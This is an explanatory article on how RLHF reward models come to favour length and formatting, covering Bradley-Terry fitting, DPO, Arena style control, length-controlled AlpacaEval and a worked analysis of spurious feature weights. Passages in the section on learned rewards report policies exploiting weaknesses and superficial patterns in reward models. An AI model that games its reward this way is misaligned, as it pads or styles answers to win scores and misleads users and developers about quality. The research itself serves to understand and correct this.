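# How reward models mistake length and style for quality, and what happens when a policy is trained against them

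## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would find the response. Developers of language models train it on records of people choosing between pairs of answers. They then use it in place of those people because it can score millions of responses, which is too many for a panel of annotators. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for turning a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

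A reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, which developers use in place of the *true reward*, the actual quality of an answer. People who compare answers often pick the longer one, or the one with headings and bullet points, so a reward model fitted to their choices can end up giving higher scores for length and formatting themselves. Training a language model to raise that score can then push it toward longer and more heavily formatted answers, whether or not they are better. The size of this effect depends on how developers fit the reward model and how they use its scores.

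### From a choice to a score

An annotator might compare two answers to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" The short answer gives one time for a soft yolk and another for a firm one, in a single sentence. The long answer gives the same two times under a heading, then adds a bulleted list of tips, a paragraph on cooking at altitude and an offer of further help. If the annotator picks the long answer, the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, both answers and the annotator's choice.

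The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides standard RLHF into four stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, then collect preference data, fit a reward model to that data, and finally train the language model against the reward model. The egg comparison belongs to the second stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the fine-tuned model generates both answers.

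Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(long beats short) = σ( r(x, long) − r(x, short) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. To build r, engineers often take the fine-tuned language model and put a layer on top that outputs a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over the dataset of

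loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Suppose that partway through training the long egg answer scores 1.2 and the short one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 people in 100 would pick the long answer. The annotator picked it, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had picked the short answer, the loss would have been 1.17. Training pushes on the gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Picking the long answer widens the gap with a push of 0.31, and picking the short one narrows it with a push of 0.69. If 69 of 100 annotators preferred the long answer, the pushes would cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap would stay at 0.8, so a fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer.

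Real datasets almost never contain a hundred judgements of one pair. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that often at most one person has scored a given pair. The reward model's scores for that pair therefore have to depend on other comparisons that share features with it, and length may be one of those features.

The annotators' choices determine only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.4, because both pairs are 0.8 apart. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the loss, even if the constant differs between prompts. So a score of 1.2 for an answer about eggs and 0.9 for an answer about tax law do not show that the egg answer is better. Developers often shift the scores to average zero, but this is a convention that the data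 do not require.

### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. A developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *RM-Bench* (2024) tried this on code and mathematics problems and found that reward models that scored higher on its benchmark also gave larger gains over the language model's single default answer.

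The language model that writes the answers is called the *policy*. If it produces the long egg answer one time in five and the short one otherwise, four draws include at least one long answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and sixteen draws do with probability 97%. Selecting the highest-scoring draw always picks a long answer if there is one. A lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.8.

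Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the best policy by this standard would put all its probability on whichever response scores highest. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, the *reference policy*, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The objective is to maximise

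average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π₀ is the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the one has moved from the other. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π/π₀), in units called nats, and it is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of a nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

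This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Under the optimal policy, the probability of each response is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible response, so developers use reinforcement learning to approximate the optimal policy.

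With only two possible answers the sum is easy. Keep the reference policy at 20% long answers and the reward gap at 0.8:

| β | Share of long answers at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 1.60 |

Nearly a third of the hypothetical annotators preferred the short answer, but at β = 0.1 the policy almost never gives it, even though the reward model represents the annotators' preferences accurately. Training can therefore make a policy almost always produce what only a modest majority of annotators preferred.

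Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change this solution, because Z(x) absorbs it, but multiplying the scores does. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different policies, and a test that checks only rankings will not detect the difference between the models.

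Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the same kind of preference data without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward as β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences within a prompt. The loss can then be written in terms of π and π₀ as −log σ(β · h(chosen) − β · h(rejected)), where h(y) is log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). Developers can minimise it directly on rows like the egg comparison, without sampling from the policy during training. The policy's log-ratios still act as a reward, and they can pick up the same biases. Lamparth and colleagues list verbosity as a recurring result of both RLHF and DPO.

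### Observational data and three kinds of shift

The two answers in the egg comparison differed in several ways. The long one had more words, a heading, bullets and a paragraph on altitude, and the annotator may have cared about any of these. Such choices are *observational* data, meaning that whoever collected them did not control which features occurred together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the typical case, in which a user types a question, a system generates two answers, and the user picks one. A *naive* reward model is one that developers fit to such data without trying to separate what caused a preference from what merely accompanied it. Observational data can reveal causes, but only under assumptions that ordinary collection often violates.

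A naive reward model may still predict very well on data similar to its training data. Problems arise under *distribution shift*, when the prompts and responses it scores differ from those it was trained on. The shift can come from the prompts, the users or the policy.

The features that made answers good on the training prompts may not make them good on new ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use conciseness as an example, since the best length for a summary is shorter than the best length for a piece of creative writing. A reward model that learned about length mainly from requests for stories would probably score long summaries too highly.

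New users have different preferences about the same text. In another of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive detailed answers full of jargon, and like them because they need the detail for their work. Untrained users tend to ask other questions and may want plainer answers. An expert's background affects both the question they ask and the answer they choose, but the dataset doesn't record that background. A reward model can therefore learn that jargon is good on niche topics, and then favor it in answers to a worried patient who asks about one.

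The annotated pairs came from some earlier model, often the reference policy. When developers use the reward model as intended, the policy generates new responses during training, and each step of optimisation moves it towards text that was rare or absent in those pairs. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the *audit distribution*, the fixed set of responses on which people test a reward model, from the responses that the trained policy produces. A reward model that does well on the audit distribution need not do well on the trained policy's responses.

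*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on a benchmark in which the model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling, where the policy doesn't change, but were a weaker guide to results in reinforcement learning. Those results could fall significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so choosing the top scorer on the benchmark did not guarantee a good policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies against successive checkpoints of one judge model and found that the most accurate checkpoint on a fixed test is not necessarily the best one to train against. Neither result isolates the shift in the policy's responses during training as the cause, though both are what one would expect from it.

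### Where learned rewards are still used

Much reinforcement learning now uses no human preferences. For mathematics and code, developers can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on it, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Even for these tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, a developer may also want to reward style, consistency or a certain length. Many other requests have no reference answer. A script could check the boiling times in the egg answers, but not whether the reader wanted the tips.

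Recent models still depend on learned rewards for requests of that kind. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) places an RLHF stage between two stages of training on verifiable rewards. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) splits reinforcement learning into a verifiable and a non-verifiable part, and uses a preference-trained model to supply the reward for the second. Developers also use reward models to select training data. For the chat portion of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several candidate answers to each prompt from another company's model and kept the one its reward model scored highest. This is best-of-n sampling used to build a dataset.

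Reward models have changed more in form than in role. Many teams now use a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. The one used for Nemotron 3 Nano reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair. NVIDIA trained it largely on human preference data and used the same recipe for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The generative reward model for Step 3.5 Flash was still trained on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one above.

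*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping conventional scalar reward models altogether. Rules and test cases handle the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the policy itself judges answers against written rubrics, and its judging and answering are trained together with only a small set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps scalar models in a mixture with rules and generative judges. It reports that scalar models give steadier signals and train more efficiently, but that policies can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. It describes generative judges as less exploitable but noisier.

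*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable. Generative reward models that reason before judging reduced the problem but still had substantial failures, so NVIDIA built a larger one.

Several of these teams also add length control to the reward by hand. In Step 3.5 Flash, the judge penalises excess length, and Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 both use an adjustment that favours the shorter responses in each group. Without the adjustment, Nemotron 3 Nano's responses lengthened quickly during RLHF, but mostly in the private reasoning before the answer. The judge did not receive that reasoning, so the Nemotron 3 Nano paper does not count its growth as exploitation of the reward model.

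## Why longer and more formatted answers win comparisons

Anthropic's HH dataset is a widely used collection of human choices between two assistant answers. Annotators chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) took from it for *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. The pattern is stronger in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a leaderboard built from votes that people cast while using a chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

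This correlation is in the data before anyone fits a reward model. The longer answer may contain something the reader wanted. A more capable model may write answers that are both longer and better, and its answers would have won at any length. Readers may also take length as a sign of care without checking what the extra text adds. Differences in who writes the prompts can also contribute. Zhao and colleagues blame raters who favour long outputs, but a count of wins is equally consistent with the longer answers being better.

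### Separating style from the model that wrote it

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public site that sends a user's prompt to two anonymous models and lets the user vote for the better answer. Its operators rank the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which estimates one strength for each language model instead of one score for each answer. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added style to the fit. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes this method, called style control.

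Each vote is one row of data. In the ordinary ranking the row records only which model was on the left, which was on the right and who won, and a logistic regression finds the strengths β that best predict the winners. Style control adds four numbers to the row, for token length, Markdown headers, bold text and lists. Each is a proportional difference:

z = (feature_left − feature_right) / (feature_left + feature_right)

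Dividing by the sum means that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large gap (0.33), while 520 against 500 hardly counts (0.02). LMSYS then normalised these values so that the features are comparable, and fitted

P(left wins) = σ( β_left − β_right + γ · z )

with one coefficient γ per style feature, shared by all models. The regression can tell β and γ apart because the same two models meet many times, and the gap in length between their answers changes from vote to vote. If the longer answer tends to win within those repeated meetings, γ for length goes up, and models that habitually write at length lose some of the credit they had in β.

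| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two responses are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead in normalised length (one standard deviation, if the normalisation is the usual kind) gives a 56% chance of winning. The same lead in lists gives less than 51%. Adding length to the regression reduces the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, while adding formatting barely changes the coefficient for length. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for length, or for something that comes with length.

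The correction moved some models a long way. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose high position had puzzled people, fell from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, while the top model overall stayed first. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th overall and from 14th to 7th on the harder prompts. Controlling for length alone raised its overall rank only to 14th, so the formatting features accounted for most of its rise. These features have a small average effect, but they can still matter for a model that formats much less than its rivals.

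LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. On a reasoning question, a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Because β is each model's average strength, it doesn't capture when a model does unusually well on a particular question. If those better answers are also longer, the regression attributes part of the win to length. So γ can overstate how much voters like length itself, and the correction can remove credit that a model earned.

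### Tone, waiting time and later votes

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji count and five categories of tone, assigned by a Gemini model, to the regression. The coefficient for length stayed nearly the same, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, a neutral one −0.026 and a negative one −0.043. Emoji made almost no difference.

In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though that figure does not control for model or length. The preferred tone also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as "Roast me".

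Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped under the extended control, while Claude 3.7 rose. The site's operators had already disclosed that the experimental Llama was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One would expect it to drop if the customisation had worked partly through style.

Scale AI fits a similar regression to its own votes. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from 9th to 5th.

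Scale AI also included loading time in its analysis and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that took longer to appear. It suggests that users read a long wait as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that something unmeasured may explain the result. The model may simply have done more useful work on the slower answers. Nobody would want to reward delay for its own sake, even though its coefficient is positive, just as the coefficient for length is.

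LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients fairly stable over time, including in votes from April to July 2025. Liu (2026) took the 140,000 conversations released with that analysis and tried to predict the winners from eleven surface features, such as word count and bold text, without using the models' identities. Given one random win and one random loss, the prediction ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In comparisons between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the figure fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14.

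Much of the raw link between length and winning seems to come from stronger models writing longer answers. Liu concludes that formatting decides which of two evenly matched models wins, but 58.5% is too close to chance to support that.

The size of the effect also depends on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to plain Bradley-Terry by default. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In May 2026 it added terms for two more biases it had noticed in votes from ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns.

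### Estimating the preference at equal length

Many evaluations use a language model instead of people to judge answers. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its average probability of winning. The benchmark's designers did not correct for length at first, because human annotators had shown a similar preference for longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's bias toward length more than they could have exploited a person's.

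Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They modelled the judge's verdicts as

P(model wins) = σ( model term + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + instruction term )

Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length has less effect. The instruction term accounts for some tasks suiting the baseline better than others. After fitting, the method sets the length term to zero, keeps the other terms and averages over the instructions.

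Length-Controlled AlpacaEval tested how easily a developer could game the score by telling models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Depending on the instruction, the baseline model's ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Controlling for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

The correction also changed the rankings. A Mistral-based system that used DPO and best-of-16 sampling had scored 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, with answers nearly twice as long. After the correction, the Mistral-based system scored 30.0% and Opus scored 40.4%. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF.

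The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. A bootstrap comparison of the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is only suggestive. The result suggests that the GPT-4 judge preferred longer answers in ways that human voters did not. It doesn't show that people are indifferent to length, because the Arena ranking of early 2024 had no style control and still reflected any preference voters had for longer answers.

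The estimated win rate at equal lengths depends on the quality of the regression used to calculate it. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, except those that were already good and close to the baseline in length. A regression without safeguards attributed the losses to the answers' shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of the length coefficient, φ, reduced it to 12.2%.

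### Whether preferring length is a mistake

Setting the length term to zero removes every effect on the verdict that comes through length, including the effect of useful information that made an answer long. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that information is the main reason long answers win. They split the quality a judge perceives into *desirability* and *information mass*. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, freedom from toxicity and other properties that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with word count. They measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text can't be predicted from the prompt.

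They tested the split by prompting GPT-4 for different kinds of answers and having a GPT-4 judge compare them with GPT-4's ordinary answers. Answers repeated three times were longer but added no information, and they won less than half the time, as did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. When the prompts did not change desirability, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. The judge was evidently not just rewarding length. But entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not whether the reader needs it, so a paragraph of invented facts could score well.

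Hu and colleagues also had people vote on whether each kind of answer was better than a reference answer. The reference was first AlpacaEval's usual one, then a GPT-4 answer in the same 200-word length range, a method they call AdapAlpaca.

| Kind of answer | People, usual reference | People, length-matched reference | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
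| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

They count the gap between the first and last columns as a failure of length control. That seems unfair, because the people in the first column were comparing answers of different lengths, while the correction estimates a preference at equal length. The correction is off by about 2 to 10 points when compared with the length-matched votes, instead of 7 to 24.

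In this study, matching the lengths removed about half of people's preference for the fuller answers and about half of their dislike of the concise ones, moving each human win rate about halfway back to 50%. That half still reflects both useful content and padding, since a longer reference usually contains more information.

Some prompts call for long answers. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open preference dataset, rated verbosity relative to the length the prompt led them to expect. If a question needs only a yes or no, a bare "yes" is succinct, and a "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore get opposite ratings on different prompts. A correction that treats all prompts alike would penalise a preference for length even where the prompt calls for a long answer.

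There is fairly strong evidence that language-model judges prefer longer answers even when the content is no better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) built 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding any facts. Judging on quality alone would produce ties or a slight preference for the shorter answer. Three of the judges instead favoured the longer one, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. In another 25 pairs, the same judges chose the complete answer over a truncated copy 88% to 100% of the time, so they favoured filler even though they could recognise real completeness. Fluent elaboration is harder to tell from substance than obvious padding, such as three pasted copies of one answer.

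*AudioJudge* (2025) tested audio models as judges on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and every model tended to prefer the longer answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, used in place of a reward model, systematically preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones.

There is less evidence on whether people prefer longer answers when the content is held fixed. *AudioJudge* cites a 2023 paper by Saito and colleagues as evidence that they do. But Hu and colleagues describe a question about whether a tweet was offensive, where GPT-4 chose a long, redundant answer and people chose the concise one. People may well share the bias to a smaller degree.

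Even a modest bias can be worrying in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety.

### Which part is spurious

A spurious feature predicts preference without making a response better. In the long answer about boiling eggs, the paragraph on altitude could be the most useful part for a reader in the mountains, and an annotator who chose the answer because of it made no mistake. The heading may have helped someone find the boiling times. But the offer of further help, and any tips that only repeated the times, added nothing useful, and an annotator who chose the answer because of them was rewarding length itself.

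Only the preference for longer answers that remains when the prompt, useful content and ease of reading are the same can fairly be called spurious. Stronger models that happen to write more win for reasons other than length, and people reasonably prefer answers that contain more of what they needed. In both cases, length only correlates with what made the answer better, but a reward model that learns to reward length will also reward a weak model for padding its answer.

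None of the figures above isolates how much people favour length or formatting for its own sake, apart from quality. Arena's 0.249 still includes differences in quality between answers, and the half that disappears under length matching includes information that readers wanted. Ordinary preference data doesn't record why an annotator chose an answer, so the row for the egg comparison is the same whether the annotator lived in the mountains or just liked the look of a long answer. To measure the effect directly, experimenters would have people judge pairs in which only the length or the formatting had been varied. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of this kind.

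## How the fitted model comes to put weight on a proxy

Even without the annotators' reasons, fitting a reward model could in principle give length zero weight, because length might explain nothing further about their preferences once the model accounts for quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that the weight is "generically" not zero. The proof is sound, but its exceptions include the case that reward modelling usually assumes. Working through these exceptions shows which conditions lead to a nonzero weight on length.

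### Solving for the weights

Each answer is represented by a list of numbers φ, called its features. Moya and colleagues call a feature causal if it determines how good the answer is, as correctness does. They treat length as spurious, assuming that changing it alone would change nobody's preference. An answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so each comparison reduces to d = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected).

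The analysis is of DPO with a *log-linear* policy, one that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ). For such a policy, the log-ratio to the reference policy is (θ − θ₀)·φ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels. Writing w for θ − θ₀, the loss on one comparison is

loss = −log σ( β w·d )

A reward model that scores answers by w·φ has this same loss with β = 1 and θ₀ = 0, so the results for w also apply to it. They hold exactly if developers train only a final scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, because that layer computes a weighted sum of fixed features. Usually developers also train the layers underneath, which changes the features during training, so the linear result is a guide to what happens rather than an exact description.

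Each comparison pushes w in the direction d, with strength β(1 − σ(βw·d)). The sigmoid makes the average push hard to solve for, but near zero it is almost a straight line: 1 − σ(z) ≈ 1/2 − z/4, with an error below 0.02 as long as z lies between −1 and 1. Substituting the line and averaging over the data gives

average push ≈ (β/2) m − (β²/4) S w

Here m is the average of d, and S is the second-moment matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of entries in d. The weights settle where the push is zero:

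w = (2/β) S⁻¹ m

The fitted weights depend on how winners' features differ from losers' on average and on how those differences vary together. When score gaps grow beyond the range where the linear approximation is accurate, the formula gives weights that are too small. Moya and colleagues corrected this in simulations by scaling up every weight by the same factor, which keeps their relative sizes unchanged.

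### Mean bias and correlation leakage

With one quality feature (c) and one length feature (s), the inverse is short enough to write out. The weight on length is

w_s = (2/β) · (S_cc m_s − S_sc m_c) / (S_cc S_ss − S_sc²)

where m_c and m_s are the winners' average leads in quality and in length, and S_sc is the average product of the two differences. The denominator is positive unless one feature is an exact multiple of the other.

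Moya and colleagues identify two ways that length can get a weight in this solution. In *mean bias*, winners are longer on average (m_s is not zero), so length gets a weight even if it is unrelated to quality. In *correlation leakage*, differences in length are correlated with differences in quality (S_sc is not zero), so length gets a weight even if winners and losers have the same average length.

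The formula subtracts the "leakage" term, although the word suggests that length picks up some of the credit due to quality. If better answers tend to be longer but winners are no longer than losers on average, then the winners are shorter than expected for their quality, and the fitted model penalises length. In ordinary preference data, both the better answers and the winners tend to be longer, so the two channels have opposite effects on the weight given to length, and the result depends on whether they cancel.

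### When the weight on length is zero

The proof defines "generically" as outside a set of measure zero, meaning a set so thin that a problem drawn at random has no chance of landing in it. Inside that set the two channels cancel exactly. With one feature of each kind, this happens when

m_s = (S_sc / S_cc) · m_c

The ratio S_sc/S_cc is the slope of the line that best predicts the length difference from the quality difference. The right-hand side is therefore how much longer the line predicts the winners will be, given how much better they are. Length gets no weight if the winners are longer by exactly that amount, and positive weight if they are longer by more than that.

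Arbitrary values of m and S would satisfy this equality only by coincidence, but here both come from the same comparisons, and the annotators' choices link them. Suppose the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and care only about quality, and the reward model's features include that quality. Then the weights that generated the choices put zero on length. No other weights predict the choices better, so with enough data the fit recovers them. The equality holds because winners are longer only to the extent that length correlates with quality.

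Anyone who trusts a reward model more or less assumes this. Moya and colleagues assume part of it too, by stipulating that spurious features don't affect preferences. Their theorem also covers annotators who don't follow Bradley-Terry, for whom the channels need not cancel. Still, the theorem alone gives little reason to expect a weight on length, because a measure-zero set can contain the most natural case.

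One of Moya and colleagues' simulations is an example of that case, with five causal and five spurious features, correlated with each other, and 10,000 comparisons labelled by the causal features alone. The overall weight on the spurious features rose past the formula's value, then drifted down, but was still above it after 15,000 steps. They attribute this to score gaps too large for the straight-line approximation. With labels like these, the weight should approach zero given enough data and training, so one would expect a slow decline.

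A lasting weight on length therefore needs a cause. The obvious candidate is that annotators like length itself, in which case the reward model accurately learns a preference that its developers may not want. Win rates, such as the 58% for longer answers in the HH dataset, can't show whether annotators have this preference.

Developers can also build preference pairs without annotators, by taking every chosen answer from one model and every rejected answer from another. Any feature that distinguishes the two models' answers then predicts which answer is chosen, whether or not it tracks quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that in pairs built from Qwen and Gemma models, the difference in length gave DPO a "trivial shortcut". For a pair of Olmo 2 models whose answers were about equally long, a logistic regression could easily tell the two apart by stylistic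 features such as bold text and hash marks. DPO on that pair also gave poor results. The paper suggests that the style shortcut was responsible but does not test this by changing the style features.

The comparisons may also make it impossible to tell two features apart. Moya and colleagues built a small reward-learning test in which every pair that differed in one particular quality feature also differed by the same amount in the spurious feature. Such pairs can't show which of the two mattered, however many there are. Training that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally, so the spurious feature ends up with half the credit.

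The remaining cause, which probably applies to every reward model, is that the model's features capture quality imperfectly. Length is easy to compute from the text, but the model can only estimate whether the boiling times in an answer about eggs are right.

A reward model can learn a proxy even when its input contains the right information. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this with simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, which could be computed from the inputs. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where the distance and the signed difference in position rise and fall together. The learned reward used the signed difference, so it favoured moving the spoon past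 the mouth and behind the person's head.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how imperfect features lead a reward model to put weight on length. Within pairs of answers, the differences in quality and in length are both normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Annotators choose on quality alone, with a weight of 1. The reward model has the exact difference in length but only an estimate of the difference in quality, with an error that also has variance 1. The example uses β = 1.

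If we also use the straight-line approximation for the annotators' choices, winners lead by an average of 0.5 in quality and 0.3 in length. The error in the quality estimate averages to zero, so neither lead changes, but it raises S_cc from 1 to 2.

| | Exact quality | Noisy quality |
|---|---|---|
| Winners' actual lead in length | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lead in length predicted from the quality feature | 0.30 | 0.15 |
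| Contribution of mean bias | +0.94 | +0.73 |
| Contribution of correlation leakage | −0.94 | −0.37 |
| Weight on length | 0 | 0.37 |
| Weight on quality | 1 | 0.39 |

(The entries are rounded, so the second column does not add up exactly.)

If the model measured quality exactly, quality would account for all of the winners' extra length, and the fit would put no weight on length. The noisy estimate of quality accounts for only half of the extra length, so the fit attributes the rest to length itself. Length ends up with almost as much weight as estimated quality, although no annotator cared about length. Using the real sigmoid curve throughout gives slightly smaller weights in the same proportion, about 0.36 for estimated quality and 0.34 for length.

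Putting weight on length improves the model's predictions if its quality estimate often misses something and better answers are usually longer, because a long answer is then evidence of quality that the estimate missed. But if the correlation between length and quality changes while the weight stays fixed, the weight can cause errors. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model scores the truly better answer higher.

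| Correlation between quality and length | Fitted model | Model that ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (as in training) | 78.5% | 75% |
| 0.35 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 70.1% | 75% |
| −0.6 | 60.7% | 75% |

The weight on length does harm once the correlation falls below about 0.35, even if it is still positive.

The weight on length depends on how accurate the quality estimate is. If the variance of the error falls from 1 to 0.25, the weight on length falls to 0.17 and the weight on quality rises to 0.72. If the variance rises to 4, the weight on length rises to 0.52 and the weight on quality falls to 0.14. So we would expect a reward model to put the most weight on length for questions where its quality estimates are least accurate.

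### Why more data from the same source does not help

The formula for w does not depend on the number of comparisons. Both m and S are averages over the process that produced the data, and a larger sample only makes the estimates of them more precise. In the worked example, more comparisons bring the fitted weights closer to 0.39 and 0.37.

Moya and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far a fitted model falls short of the best possible one when it is used on data that differ from its training data. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first comes from having a finite sample and, apart from a small remainder due to regularisation, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The second comes from the change in the data and does not depend on n. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that this is because mean bias and leakage depend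 only on the distribution that the comparisons come from.

In the first of these papers, Moya and colleagues also tested the claim on a small neural network, in a set-up much like the worked example. A hidden quality variable determined which item was better. The network received ten noisy readings of that variable and several spurious features, all scrambled together by a fixed random function. They trained it on between 2,000 and 128,000 comparisons, then reversed the spurious correlation. The network then picked the better item only about 25% of the time, and training on more comparisons made no visible difference.

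That figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for length. One of the spurious features tracked quality with far less noise than any of the causal ones, so training strongly favored relying on it, and length is a much weaker clue to an answer's quality. The experiment does show that the failure can persist despite a 64-fold increase in data when the model is nonlinear. As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*, which adds comparisons between equally good answers.

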